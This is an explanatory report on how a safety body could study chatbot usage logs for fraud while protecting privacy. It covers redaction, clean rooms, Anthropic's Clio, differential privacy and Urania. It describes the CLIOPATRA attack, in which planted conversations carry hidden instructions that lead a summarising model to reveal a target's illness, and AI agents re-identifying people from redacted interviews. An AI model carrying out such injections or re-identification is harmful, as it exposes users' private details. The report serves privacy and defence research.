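Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested how well redaction works. They used a language model to write 822 interviews based on public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, then removed names and other direct identifiers. They tested whether 15 combinations of models and settings could identify the people. The best five succeeded in 47% to 48% of cases. Without web search, three models identified 15% to 28% using only what they learned in training.

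Wen and Li then applied further protection to 143 of the transcripts and repeated the test with 12 of the combinations. They chose only transcripts in which at least one combination had already succeeded, so the rates below are much higher than for a random sample.

| Further protection | Characters changed | Average success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Software masks names, places and similar items | 0.42% | 62.0% |
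| The same, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| A specially trained model finds revealing passages and software removes them | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| A model replaces true details with plausible false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After standard masking, the method closest to what happened to Tom's message, at least one combination still identified the person in 85.3% of the 143 transcripts. Substituting false details worked better, but it would ruin some research. If the software turned Tom's night shift into a day shift, AISI would draw the wrong conclusion about why the scam worked. Some models also noticed contradictions in the altered transcripts and dismissed them as transcription errors.

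A wrong identification can also do harm. When a model found the right person in its search results but chose someone else, it named a specific, unconnected individual 81.6% of the time. In a file of suspected fraud, that could attach a criminal's conversation to an innocent person. For six of the combinations, the answers the model marked as high-confidence were right between 89% and 97% of the time, so someone with bad intentions could discard most of the wrong answers by keeping only the high-confidence ones.

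None of this evidence gives a re-identification rate for ordinary chat logs. Wen and Li found 43 probable matches among Anthropic's 1,250 real interviews, or 3.4%. But those interviews were about people's work, and most people asking about a suspicious email reveal less. Even a tenth of that rate would mean more than 300 identifiable conversations in AISI's 100,000. Cheap AI agents also weaken any argument that redacted transcripts are legally anonymous, because they add to the means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use. AISI and the provider would be safer treating redaction as a useful precaution and assuming that a determined reader could still identify some users.

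### Keeping the conversations with the provider

A provider can avoid sending transcripts by setting up a clean room, a controlled computer system in which outsiders can analyse data but can't take it away. In the simplest version, a few vetted researchers log in and read conversations on screen. They can't copy the text, and someone checks their notes and tables before they leave the system. AISI could use one to read 1,000 flagged conversations and measure how many flags were wrong.

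A secure room makes a mass leak much less likely, but it can't stop a researcher from recognising a user and remembering what they wrote. It doesn't remove the legal obstacles either, because in Britain and the United States, letting an official read a chat on the provider's screen would probably still count as disclosing it.

A stricter clean room admits only the researchers' program. It can run in a secure enclave, protected hardware in which a program can process data without the machine's operator reading it. An AISI query might work like this:

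1. AISI writes a program to count the flagged November conversations in which a user claimed to be running staff training after the chatbot had refused a request. It tests the program on invented conversations.
2. The provider reads the program to make sure that it can't copy users' words into the result. Both sides record its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
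3. The enclave's chip sends both sides a signed statement with the fingerprint of the program it has loaded. If the fingerprints match, the provider releases the key that unlocks the conversations.
4. The program runs in the enclave and produces a table.
5. A reviewer checks the table. A total of 640 conversations can go to AISI, but a breakdown by town that shows one in Dover can't.

The provider can already read its own logs, so running the query in an enclave on the provider's premises does little for users' privacy. An enclave helps more if another company's computers hold the data. The signed statement is also useful to AISI because it shows that the provider ran the agreed program unaltered. Enclave hardware has had security flaws, so the provider would still have to limit who could access the machine.

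An enclave could also hide the program from the provider, which might appeal to a safety body whose list of fraud phrases came from a secret source. But the provider then couldn't check that the program wasn't copying out users' messages. Someone both sides trusted would need to inspect the program.

According to OpenAI's filing, the company de-identified a million messages from its own logs for a 2025 study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, and did not let anyone on the research team read them. No safety body appears to have used a clean room or an enclave to study a provider's usage logs. The Canadian institute's known access to OpenAI covers the company's procedures, and Anthropic's arrangement for outside researchers involves summaries, not transcripts.

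### Who controls the questions

In the New York Times case, OpenAI offered something close to a clean room query. It would search the 20 million conversations for agreed terms and for runs of words that matched the newspapers' articles, and hand over only the conversations it found. For the rest, it would provide statistics from classifiers. The newspapers and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations would be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million, so OpenAI could have kept nearly all the irrelevant ones private.

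The newspapers refused, and according to OpenAI, the only reason they gave was concern about "work product", the legal protection for lawyers' preparations. Search terms can reveal what a lawyer is trying to prove. The court ordered OpenAI to hand over the full sample, partly because the remaining conversations were relevant to OpenAI's defence that people mostly use ChatGPT for other things.

Trust in OpenAI's account of its data has since declined. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the additional 88 million conversations as "recently discovered". *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that in July the newspapers asked the judge to penalise OpenAI for allegedly hiding datasets and logs and misrepresenting its ability to search them. These are one side's allegations,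 but they show a weakness in any system where the company holds the data, because outsiders can only ask about records they know exist.

AISI would be in a weaker position than the newspapers, because it has no judge to appeal to. If every query needed the provider's approval, the provider could reject an embarrassing one, such as how often its classifier missed an obvious fraud. It could also approve the query but load an incomplete set of conversations. The enclave's signed statement wouldn't reveal the omission, because it covers only the program, not the data.

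If AISI had complete freedom over the programs it sends in, it could use them to count payroll scams, but also to look for everyone who asked about a protest, or for one named person. For US CAISI, sending in any program could also turn the company's search into a government search, because officials would be choosing what the company searches for.

Before the first query, the two sides could agree which subjects AISI may study and on what grounds the provider may refuse, and ask an independent reviewer to decide disputes. They could also publish the queries, delaying publication of any that would warn fraudsters. To check that the data was complete, AISI could make 50 payroll-email requests from ordinary accounts of its own and see whether its program found all those that the provider's classifier should have flagged.

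Approved queries would not be enough to find a trick that nobody has thought of. A program that looks for the staff-training excuse will miss a fraudster who claims to be writing a play about a payroll clerk. To find new tricks, someone has to read a random sample of conversations, including ones that no classifier flagged. Software that AISI has checked could pick the sample, and a few AISI researchers could read the redacted text in the clean room.

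## Summaries of many conversations and how they can leak

A language model can do much of the reading that AISI's researchers would otherwise have to do. In December 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Claude reads a large sample of conversations, groups them and describes each group, and an analyst sees the descriptions instead of the conversations. The system can find kinds of misuse that nobody thought to search for, but it can also leak private information. In tests published in 2026, researchers got copies of the system to reveal which illness an invented user had.

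### From conversations to groups

Clio has five main stages, which *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. The table follows the request for a Marlow Freight payroll email through these stages, using invented figures and wording.

| Stage | What happens | The payroll email |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Describe | A small Claude model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences and without names | "The user asked for a payroll email and, after a refusal, said it was for staff training" |
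| 2. Group | Software turns each description into numbers that represent its meaning, and groups descriptions whose numbers are close | 412 similar descriptions form one group |
| 3. Drop small groups | Clio removes groups with too few conversations or too few accounts | The 412 come from 370 accounts, so the group stays. A group of six about one football club's ticket office goes |
| 4. Summarise | A larger Claude model reads some of the group's descriptions, and some from outside it, then writes a name and a two-sentence summary | "Write payroll emails for claimed staff training" |
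| 5. Check | A model scores the summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score 1 or 2 | The summary names no person or firm and scores 5 |

The summary no longer mentions Marlow Freight or its head of payroll, but AISI would still learn from it that many users give staff training as their reason. Clio also sorts the groups into broader categories, so an analyst could start at business writing and work down to payroll emails.

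The model that writes the summary receives only the short descriptions from the first stage. If those left out the chatbot's refusal, the group would look like ordinary office work. Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 descriptions by hand and judged 96% of them accurate. The main problem was that descriptions of long conversations about several subjects sometimes left out part of what the user had asked for.

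The minimum group size that protects people with unusual problems also hides unusual crimes. One user planning a shooting would not form a group, nor would a fraudster who requested the same email twelve times from one account. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is no use for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

### What the original tests measured

To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct topic out of 20 broad options, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs. The researchers attributed part of the drop to Claude's tendency to avoid writing realistic harmful conversations. The lower figure is more relevant to a study of crime, but neither test measured whether Clio could tell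 a fraudster from a security trainer.

In a privacy test of 5,000 real conversations, about 10% of the originals contained details that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. That fell to about 1.5% of the first-stage descriptions and to none of the group summaries. A Claude model did this scoring. It had classified about 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but those examples didn't include anyone deliberately trying to get private details past it.

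A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, nearly all of it for the first stage. Human reviewers would need thousands of hours to read that many.

### Why enforcement needs a link to accounts

Anthropic runs Clio differently to catch people who break its rules. In one case described by Tamkin and colleagues, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke the rules. Investigators then looked at the accounts, concluded that someone was running them automatically to produce search spam, and removed them.

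In safety runs like this one, Anthropic leaves out the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. According to the paper's appendix, these staff can also open the individual records behind a group, while other employees see only the summaries. Anthropic said it did not ban anyone automatically based on a Clio group.

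An investigator needs this link because a description of spam doesn't show which accounts to close. It can also protect users, since someone who opens the conversations may notice that an account belongs to an ordinary marketing firm.

Because AISI has no accounts to close, it needs to know only that the staff-training excuse works and roughly how many people have tried it, so that it can warn banks or improve its own tests. If its report included a code for each account, police could take the codes to the provider with a warrant, and everyone in the group would become a possible suspect. Tamkin and colleagues found that about 3% of the conversations in an average group didn't clearly belong there. At that rate, about 12 of the 412 payroll requests wouldn't clearly belong, and many of the others might come from genuine trainers. The codes would also make it harder to argue that the report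 was anonymous under UK law, or just a statistic under US law.

Even if the report leaves out the codes, the company's own systems contain the link. Police who read about the 412 requests could still seek a reverse-prompt warrant for the names, but they would have to persuade a judge first.

Clio can also check a provider's classifiers, and AISI could use the results without knowing who the users were. Tamkin and colleagues compared the classifiers' flags with a separate score from Claude across 500,000 conversations. Groups of conversations with many flags but low scores suggested false alarms, including job applications and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters. Groups with few flags but high scores suggested misses, such as requests to translate sexually explicit text. Because this method uses one AI model to check another, it can't detect anything that both miss.

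### The pilot with outside researchers

On 26 August 2026 Anthropic published the results of a pilot in which outsiders chose the questions to study about its usage data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) names three partners, none of them a government body: METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models; Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab; and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab. Anthropic believes they were the first outsiders to run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data.

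Each team wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation and tested them on WildChat, where the team could check the answers against the text. Anthropic's lawyers and privacy staff reviewed the final questions. The company then ran them on about 250,000 conversations per team from April and May, and its staff read every group summary before handing over the results. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the samples included no business or API customers, and the teams never saw the sampled conversations.

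The contracts let the teams publish what they liked unless Anthropic objected on one of four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Stanford found, for example, that more than half of the conversations involved consequential work, meaning tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo. AISI could ask for similar terms, but Anthropic chose partners it already knew and trusted, and described the process as slow and expensive.

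Some of the groups showed people breaking Anthropic's rules, although the studies weren't about crime. Anthropic shared most of these groups with the researchers but held back descriptions of how users had got round its safeguards. It altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study. The group called "Write payroll emails for claimed staff training" would probably have been altered or removed, because its name reveals the method. AISI would want the details Anthropic held back, so it would need an agreement to receive them in confidence.

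Anthropic also sends its enforcement team the groups that show violations. A research study could therefore lead to an investigation of the users in it, even if the researchers never learn who those users are. Anthropic has agreed to share aggregate findings with Australia. It tells users that it may share such findings with outside audiences, but few users would guess from this that a government body was studying crime.

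### Why group sizes don't measure crime

AISI couldn't treat the 412 payroll requests as a count of attempted fraud. Anthropic warns that the summaries tend to overstate harm, partly because Claude is instructed to prefer group names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. For example, ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". If Claude is asked to identify a problem in every conversation, it will find one each time, however minor.

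Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. Each conversation goes into only one group, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. So if the payroll group grew from 412 to 494 the next month, AISI couldn't conclude that such requests had risen by a fifth. Anthropic recommends counting with fixed categories and using the open-ended groups to understand what each category contains.

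Even with fixed categories, rare misuse is hard to measure in a sample. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which requests that broke its election rules made up about 0.002%. If that is a share of the whole sample, it means about five conversations, and another sample from the same week could easily have contained three or eight.

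### The privacy audit

Before publishing the groups from the pilot, Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to identify someone from them. The lab had two weeks, $1,000 of Claude credit and a document setting out the privacy harms Anthropic wanted to prevent, such as linking a named person to a conversation or learning something sensitive about a small congregation.

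The lab could not identify any user. It did link one group to a popular open-source project, because the summary contained wording distinctive to that project. Anthropic didn't count this as a breach, since the link revealed nothing about any particular person, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially. A higher minimum would make the summaries safer but less useful for studying crime. With a minimum of 500 accounts, for instance, the payroll group would disappear.

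The lab worked from finished summaries, so it had no chance to test what happens when someone adds conversations to the sample beforehand.

### Planted conversations

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had already tried such an attack on their own copies of Clio. The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's and contain hidden instructions that lead the summarising model to reveal the target's private details.

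The targets were 100 invented people. Claude wrote a realistic medical conversation for each one, and the researchers mixed these into samples of 1,000 conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and had to pick the target's disease from a list.

| Models used in the copy | Targets for whom the attacker was confident, out of 100 | Correct answers when the attacker had to answer for all 100 |
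| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 65, with one wrong answer | 81 |
| Llama | 20, all correct | 42 |
| Gemma | 19, all correct | 44 |
| Claude | 17, all correct | 39 |
| None: a guess from age, gender and symptom | Not applicable | 22 |

The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from a copy of Clio built on Qwen, a family of Chinese models, although Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude. The 17% figure for Claude is a better guide to Anthropic's own system. It is still a serious failure for a tool meant to reveal nothing about individuals, because the attacker knew which answers to trust.

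Larger samples gave more protection. In a version of the test where the attacker knew five symptoms, the copy built on Claude revealed the diseases of 26 targets when the sample had 1,000 conversations, eight when it had 10,000 and two when it had 100,000.

Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio's final privacy check on 163 summaries from which the attacker had extracted a disease, and all of them passed. More than half got the top score, with the explanation that ages, genders and illnesses are common details, but such details can identify someone when combined. Colleagues of Tom Ashby, the payroll clerk on dialysis, would know roughly how old he was and might have noticed that he was often unwell.

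The results assume that the attacker knows which models the system uses and the minimum group size, can open enough accounts to plant the conversations, and can read the summaries. The tests also always included the target's conversation in the sample, which is the assumption that favours the attacker most. If a provider randomly sampled 250,000 of its 100 million conversations, each conversation would have a one in 400 chance of being selected.

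A study of crime could lose much of that protection, because it would draw on a smaller pool of conversations. If a provider's classifier flagged 110,000 conversations for fraud in November, AISI's sample of 100,000 would include about nine in ten of them.

### Anthropic's response and the researchers' reply

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publishing. The company commented on how feasible the attack was, acknowledged the overall risk of such attacks, and listed defences it was exploring, including better filtering of sensitive details and limits on who could use Clio.

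In its August appendix, Anthropic called planting conversations possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act or what the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in the random sample, form a large enough group, and get past automated and human review.

Annamalai and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that the audit had not ruled out their attack. A researcher in the programme, or an acquaintance of one, might know the study's design in advance and plant conversations to match. Anthropic had considered malicious researchers and planted conversations separately, but not together. If the design is not secret, Annamalai and colleagues argued, the system's privacy depends mainly on how hard it is to insert very large numbers of conversations,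 and Anthropic's misuse report describes networks with thousands of accounts.

The pilot's data was probably safe from this attack because each sample was two and a half times the size of the largest one in the tests, and Anthropic's staff read every summary. Human review isn't complete protection, though, because the researchers also built a version of the attack that produced harmless-looking summaries. A government would find it harder to keep a study's dates and questions secret, since the study might involve several departments, a published contract and parliamentary questions.

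Ted, a privacy consultant, criticised Anthropic's original approach more broadly in *Research highlight*. He wrote that nobody takes a new cryptographic protocol seriously without a careful analysis of possible attackers, and that people should expect the same of systems sold as preserving privacy. He accepted that Clio might not need a formal mathematical guarantee while its results stayed inside the company. But he wrote this before the pilot, and Anthropic has since put the group summaries online for anyone to download.

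AISI could reduce the risk by keeping the summaries confidential and publishing only its conclusions. An attacker who can't read the summaries gains nothing by planting conversations. Confidentiality would also support the argument that the summaries are anonymous under UK law.

### OpenAI's fixed categories

OpenAI's 2025 study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, used a method with fewer ways to leak private information. According to Annamalai and colleagues, software first removes personal details from the messages. Five classifiers then assign labels from fixed lists, the longest of which has 333 entries, and OpenAI publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users. No model writes a free-text summary that could include a user's illness or password.

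OpenAI now regularly publishes similar figures as OpenAI Signals. The 26 October release, in *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), covers 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries. OpenAI gives figures for smaller areas, such as US states, only where its privacy thresholds allow. An unofficial copy of OpenAI's download page also describes differential privacy, which adds random noise to the published numbers.

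Annamalai and colleagues point out that even with fixed categories, a rare combination of labels could single someone out, and an attacker could plant conversations to push a small group over the 100-user minimum. They have not tested either possibility on OpenAI's system.

For a safety body, the bigger drawback of a fixed list is that it contains only the categories its designers thought of. A classifier with a label for payroll emails would count the Marlow Freight request every month, but it would probably file a new kind of fraud under business writing. AISI could ask a provider to use both a fixed list and open-ended summaries. A few AISI researchers would read the summaries in confidence to look for new kinds of misuse, and the provider would add a category for each one they found and publish the monthly count.

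## Differential privacy and its cost for finding rare crimes

Clio's protections depend on language models following their instructions. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change an analysis's published results, usually by adding random noise to them. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced the idea in 2006, and Google researchers have since applied it to chatbot conversations. Differential privacy protects people well but, like Clio's minimum group size, it can also hide a small group of criminals.

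### What the definition promises

Suppose a provider could run the same analysis on two sets of logs. One includes Tom Ashby, the payroll clerk on dialysis. The other is identical except that everything he wrote is missing. The analysis is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D and D′ are the two sets of logs, in either order. M is the analysis, including its random noise, and Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the probability that its result on D is in S. The number e is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) controls how far the two probabilities can differ. With an ε of 1, Tom's presence can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance for exceeding this limit. Delta (δ) is the size of that allowance.

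The inequality must hold for every user, whatever the reader of the results already knows. If a colleague thinks there is a 10% chance that Tom's chats are in the data, results released with ε = 1 can raise that estimate to at most 23%, ignoring δ.

The limit also holds when an attacker plants conversations, as Annamalai and colleagues did with Clio. If a system hides groups smaller than 50 and adds no noise, an attacker could plant 49 conversations and check whether Tom's makes the group appear. With noise in the count, the group might appear without Tom's conversation or stay hidden with it, so the attacker couldn't be sure whether it was there.

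Differential privacy doesn't stop the provider from reading its own logs, and it doesn't hide general facts. If the results show that fraudsters target payroll clerks who work alone at night, readers learn something about every such clerk, including those who have never used a chatbot.

The protection also weakens with each release. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, explain that two analyses with the same ε have a combined limit of 2ε. Twelve monthly releases, each with an ε of 1, would therefore have a combined limit of 12 for someone who used the chatbot every month.

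### Why each person should count once

Many systems protect one conversation instead of one person, so D and D′ differ by a single conversation. This protection is much weaker for anyone who uses a chatbot often. With an ε of 1 per conversation, the limit for someone with 300 conversations is an ε of 300, which gives no protection in practice.

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) describes a remedy in which the analysis first combines everything a user contributed, then caps that user's total influence before adding noise. The simplest cap counts each user once. Under that cap, a fraudster who requests 500 payroll emails adds only one to the total, so the results can't show that a single account was unusually busy.

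In practice a provider would count accounts. A person with five accounts would count five times and get less protection.

NIST has published guidelines for evaluating differential privacy claims, and notes that a lack of standards can make the method hard to use well. A safety body should ask what values of ε and δ were used, whether the guarantee applies to each person or each conversation, and how many releases it covers.

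### A dozen patients or a dozen criminals

In a hypothetical example, a provider wants to publish the topics that users raised in November. The topic names come from the conversations, and each user counts once, towards one topic. The provider sets ε at 1 and δ at one in a million.

For each topic, it counts the users and adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and here has an average size of 1/ε. It publishes the topic only if the noisy count is above this threshold:

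1 + ln(1/(2δ)) / ε = 1 + ln(500,000) ≈ 14.1

At this level, a topic that only one person raised has a one in a million chance of appearing, because the noise would have to exceed 13.1. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026) traces this method to 2009 research on releasing search queries.

If 400 users asked for payroll emails and claimed to be running staff training, the topic would appear, and its count would usually be off by no more than one or two. If 12 people were testing a new way to divert wages, the topic would appear only if the noise added more than 2.1 to their count, which happens about 6% of the time. Questions from 12 patients about a rare disease would have the same chance of appearing, because the rule uses only the number of people.

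A cleverer rule couldn't do much better. If no user has raised a topic, the chance of discovering it in the logs is zero. Under the definition of differential privacy, the first person to raise it can increase that chance to at most δ, and each further person can at most multiply the chance by about 2.7 and add another δ. After 12 people, the chance is still at most about 9.5%.

The provider could choose a larger ε. The table keeps δ at one in a million, and its last column shows, ignoring δ, how high a 10% suspicion that a particular person is in the data could rise.

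| ε | Threshold | Chance of publishing a topic raised by 4 people | Chance for 12 people | A 10% suspicion could become |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 132.2 | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% | 11% |
| 1 | 14.1 | 0.002% | 6% | 23% |
| 2 | 7.6 | 0.04% | Over 99.9% | 45% |
| 5 | 3.6 | 92% | Almost 100% | 94% |

An ε of 2 would reveal nearly every group of 12, which would appeal to AISI. But it would reveal the 12 patients' topic just as reliably, and it would still hide a gang of four. An ε of 5 would probably reveal the gang, but each user's privacy guarantee would be weak.

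If the provider wanted to keep a year of monthly releases within a total ε of 1 and a total δ of one in a million, it could use only a twelfth of each per month. The threshold would rise to about 188 people and the average error to 12. The 400 payroll requests would still appear, but many smaller frauds would not.

The provider needs the threshold only because the topic names come from users, and publishing a name that only one person raised would expose that person. If the provider fixes the list of topics before looking at the logs, it can publish a noisy count for every topic, including those with no users. With an ε of 1, a listed fraud with 12 users would normally show a count between 9 and 15. The threshold therefore hides small groups doing something new, but a provider with a fixed list can still count a rare crime that somebody has already thought of. As with any rare crime, though,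 false alarms could far outnumber real cases.

### How Urania summarises conversations

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, introduced what they call the first differentially private system for summarising chatbot conversations. Like Clio, it groups conversations and describes each group, but it adds noise along the way:

1. The system summarises each conversation and turns the summary into numbers, as Clio does.
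2. A noisy clustering method picks a set of central points. The software assigns each conversation to the nearest one but never publishes the assignments.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each group and drops groups that look too small. For the rest, a language model picks up to five keywords per sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most common.
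4. A language model writes a title and description from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

The last step adds no privacy risk, because further processing of a differentially private result can't weaken the guarantee. Hidden instructions in a planted chat never reach the model that writes the description. Each earlier step reduces privacy somewhat, and the steps' ε values add together.

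The keywords protect users but lose detail. The payroll group's description could mention staff training only if the list contained suitable words and enough of the sampled conversations matched them. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. A simplified version of Clio filed the chat under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

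Liu and colleagues built the simplified Clio because Anthropic's code was not public, and ran both it and Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M. They measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania also found, and asked a language model which system's summary better described a conversation. Each ε value below is the total across all stages, including building the keyword list.

| Setting | Total ε | Topics Urania also found | Model preferred Urania's summary |
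| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | No limit | 91% | Not tested |
| Weakest protection | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| Weak | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| Strongest protection | 5 | 8% | 64% |

Urania produced about 3,700 groups at the weakest privacy setting and 300 at the strongest. Both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored their summaries separately, so the preference scores are less reassuring than they look. Liu and colleagues suspected that the model was biased toward broad descriptions and that human readers would notice the lost detail more. The topic figures are more relevant to research on crime, because a vague summary that reads well could still omit the payroll fraud.

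In a small leakage test, Liu and colleagues put one sensitive health conversation among 99 others in half of 200 runs, then tried to tell from the summaries which runs contained it. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.58 against the simplified Clio and 0.53 against Urania. With 100 runs of each kind, the difference between the two scores could easily be chance, and the attack was much simpler than one that plants conversations.

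That test used an ε of 21, which makes the formal guarantee very weak. Knop and Liu's claim that the guarantee makes it "impossible for the LLM to reveal sensitive data" is therefore too strong. At such settings, the fixed list of common keywords probably protects Tom more than the guarantee does. Urania's guarantee also covers only a single conversation, and Liu and colleagues left protection for a whole user to future work.

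### Urania on real data, and its rivals

Google has since used Urania on real conversations, with much stronger privacy protection. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making or editing images, with a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation. The study dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations and still found quite specific trends, such as pictures of people crying with celebrities in convenience stores.

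The amount of noise doesn't depend on how many people use the service, so the noise matters less in a larger collection. This helps with measuring trends, whose counts grow with the number of users, but not with finding a gang of 12, which stays the same size. Tucker-Ray and colleagues also couldn't read any conversations to check the classifications, or tell whether one person had several conversations. In a study of fraud, they could not have checked whether a flagged group consisted of criminals or security trainers.

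Two newer systems from Google researchers are designed to preserve more detail. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) replaces the noisy clustering. It publishes keywords that pass a threshold, uses a language model to propose topics from them, and sorts the conversations into those topics. Its privacy guarantee can cover all of a person's conversations, unlike Urania's. If no keyword passes, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge, so a topic's name alone isn't evidence that anyone raised it.

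*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) also uses a model's general knowledge to add plausible categories that the threshold might have hidden. With an ε of 1, it supported correct answers to 63% of factual questions about WildChat, compared with 6% for Urania. The comparison favours SHIP, because it was designed to answer such questions and Urania was designed to explore general themes. SHIP had trouble with long sequences of topics, which matters for crime because each step may be common even if the full sequence is rare. For example, AISI would want to know how many people asked for a payroll email, were refused, claimed to be running staff training and then asked for a fake login page.

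### Adding noise inside a secure enclave

A provider could promise to add noise and then not do it. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a Google system that lets outsiders check. Google uses it with Recorder, a Pixel phone app that transcribes speech. If a phone's owner has agreed to help improve the app, the phone encrypts some transcripts and specifies which programs may process them. Inside a secure enclave, a small language model assigns each transcript to a topic, and another program counts the topics and adds noise. Google receives only the noisy counts. The code is public, and the phones check that the system managing the decryption keys is running the published version.

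An analyst can change the question without weakening the privacy guarantee. AISI could ask how many users claimed, after a refusal, to be running staff training. If it tried to single out one named person instead, the noise would hide the answer. But differential privacy doesn't restrict which topics a government may study.

Lagzdin and Ramage give an ε of 1 per user for their published example. But Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, say the system treats each upload from a device as a separate unit. The guarantee therefore covers a user only if the device's upload schedule is set up carefully. Google planned to add more flexible units. Cheu and colleagues also warn that the system doesn't yet prevent leaks through clues such as a program's running time.

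A slide in Tandon (2026), *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, shows how differential privacy can hide rare subjects. The system releases the counts for reminders and business meetings but withholds the count for an "alien encounter". According to Tandon, a single run can handle roughly 100,000 inputs using a fairly small model on ordinary processors. That is about the size of AISI's request for flagged conversations.

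In May 2026 Google announced a version that relies less on the enclave. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes how devices send encrypted numbers, which the server adds without decrypting them individually. Small groups of devices then help decrypt only the total, with noise added. An attacker who broke into the enclave would still not see any one person's data.

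Google plans to use this version to measure how well SafetyCore, an Android service that helps detect unwanted content, catches threats. AISI would want a similar measurement of a provider's fraud classifier. But the server only adds up numbers, so each phone has to classify content itself first, and researchers can't use the totals to look for an unfamiliar kind of fraud.

### Which questions the method can answer

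Measuring trends requires fixed categories, as it does with Clio. If "payroll emails" is defined the same way every month, a rise from 412 users to 494 is detectable because it is far larger than the noise at an ε of 1. Changes in the classifier or in who uses the service could still explain the rise.

| AISI's question | Can it get an answer? |
| --- | --- |
| Are requests for payroll emails rising? | Yes, with a fixed category and a limit on total ε |
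| What share of those users claim to be running staff training? | Yes, if there are hundreds of them |
| Is the excuse more common in Britain than in Germany? | Yes, if both countries have enough users |
| Are a dozen people using a trick already on the list? | Roughly, if the classifier is accurate enough |
| Have a dozen people invented a new trick? | Usually not, at an ε of 1 or less |
| Who sent the request? | No |

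The limits apply to results released from the analysis, so the provider's own investigators could still find the 12 people testing a new fraud. They could warn AISI about the method, but differential privacy would not cover that separate disclosure.

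## Conversations the company does not keep or cannot read

A provider can share conversations in any of these ways only if it holds them in a form it can read. Sometimes it doesn't, because it discards the text immediately, can't decrypt it or never received it.

### Zero data retention

Suppose the payroll fraudster works at an accounting firm and uses Claude through software the firm has built on Anthropic's API. If the firm has a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement, Claude writes the email and Anthropic stores neither the request nor the answer. Anthropic's *API and data retention* now calls this "Legacy ZDR". The arrangement doesn't cover personal accounts or most use of Anthropic's own business apps. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar one for eligible API customers.

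Automated filters still check each request as it arrives. If they flag a chat, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years despite the arrangement. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report. The arrangement also does not cover some features. For example, when customers send requests in bulk for later processing, Anthropic keeps them for 29 days. But nobody can later sample ordinary chats at random to find out what the filters missed.

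Sometimes a company other than the model's developer holds the log. Businesses can use models from several developers through Amazon Bedrock. When Bedrock retains conversations to detect abuse, Amazon stores them and doesn't share them with the developer, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. An agreement between AISI and Anthropic wouldn't cover those logs unless Amazon joined it.

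### Misuse spread over many requests

A filter that examines one request at a time can miss an attack divided into harmless-looking steps. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI manager gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access in another.

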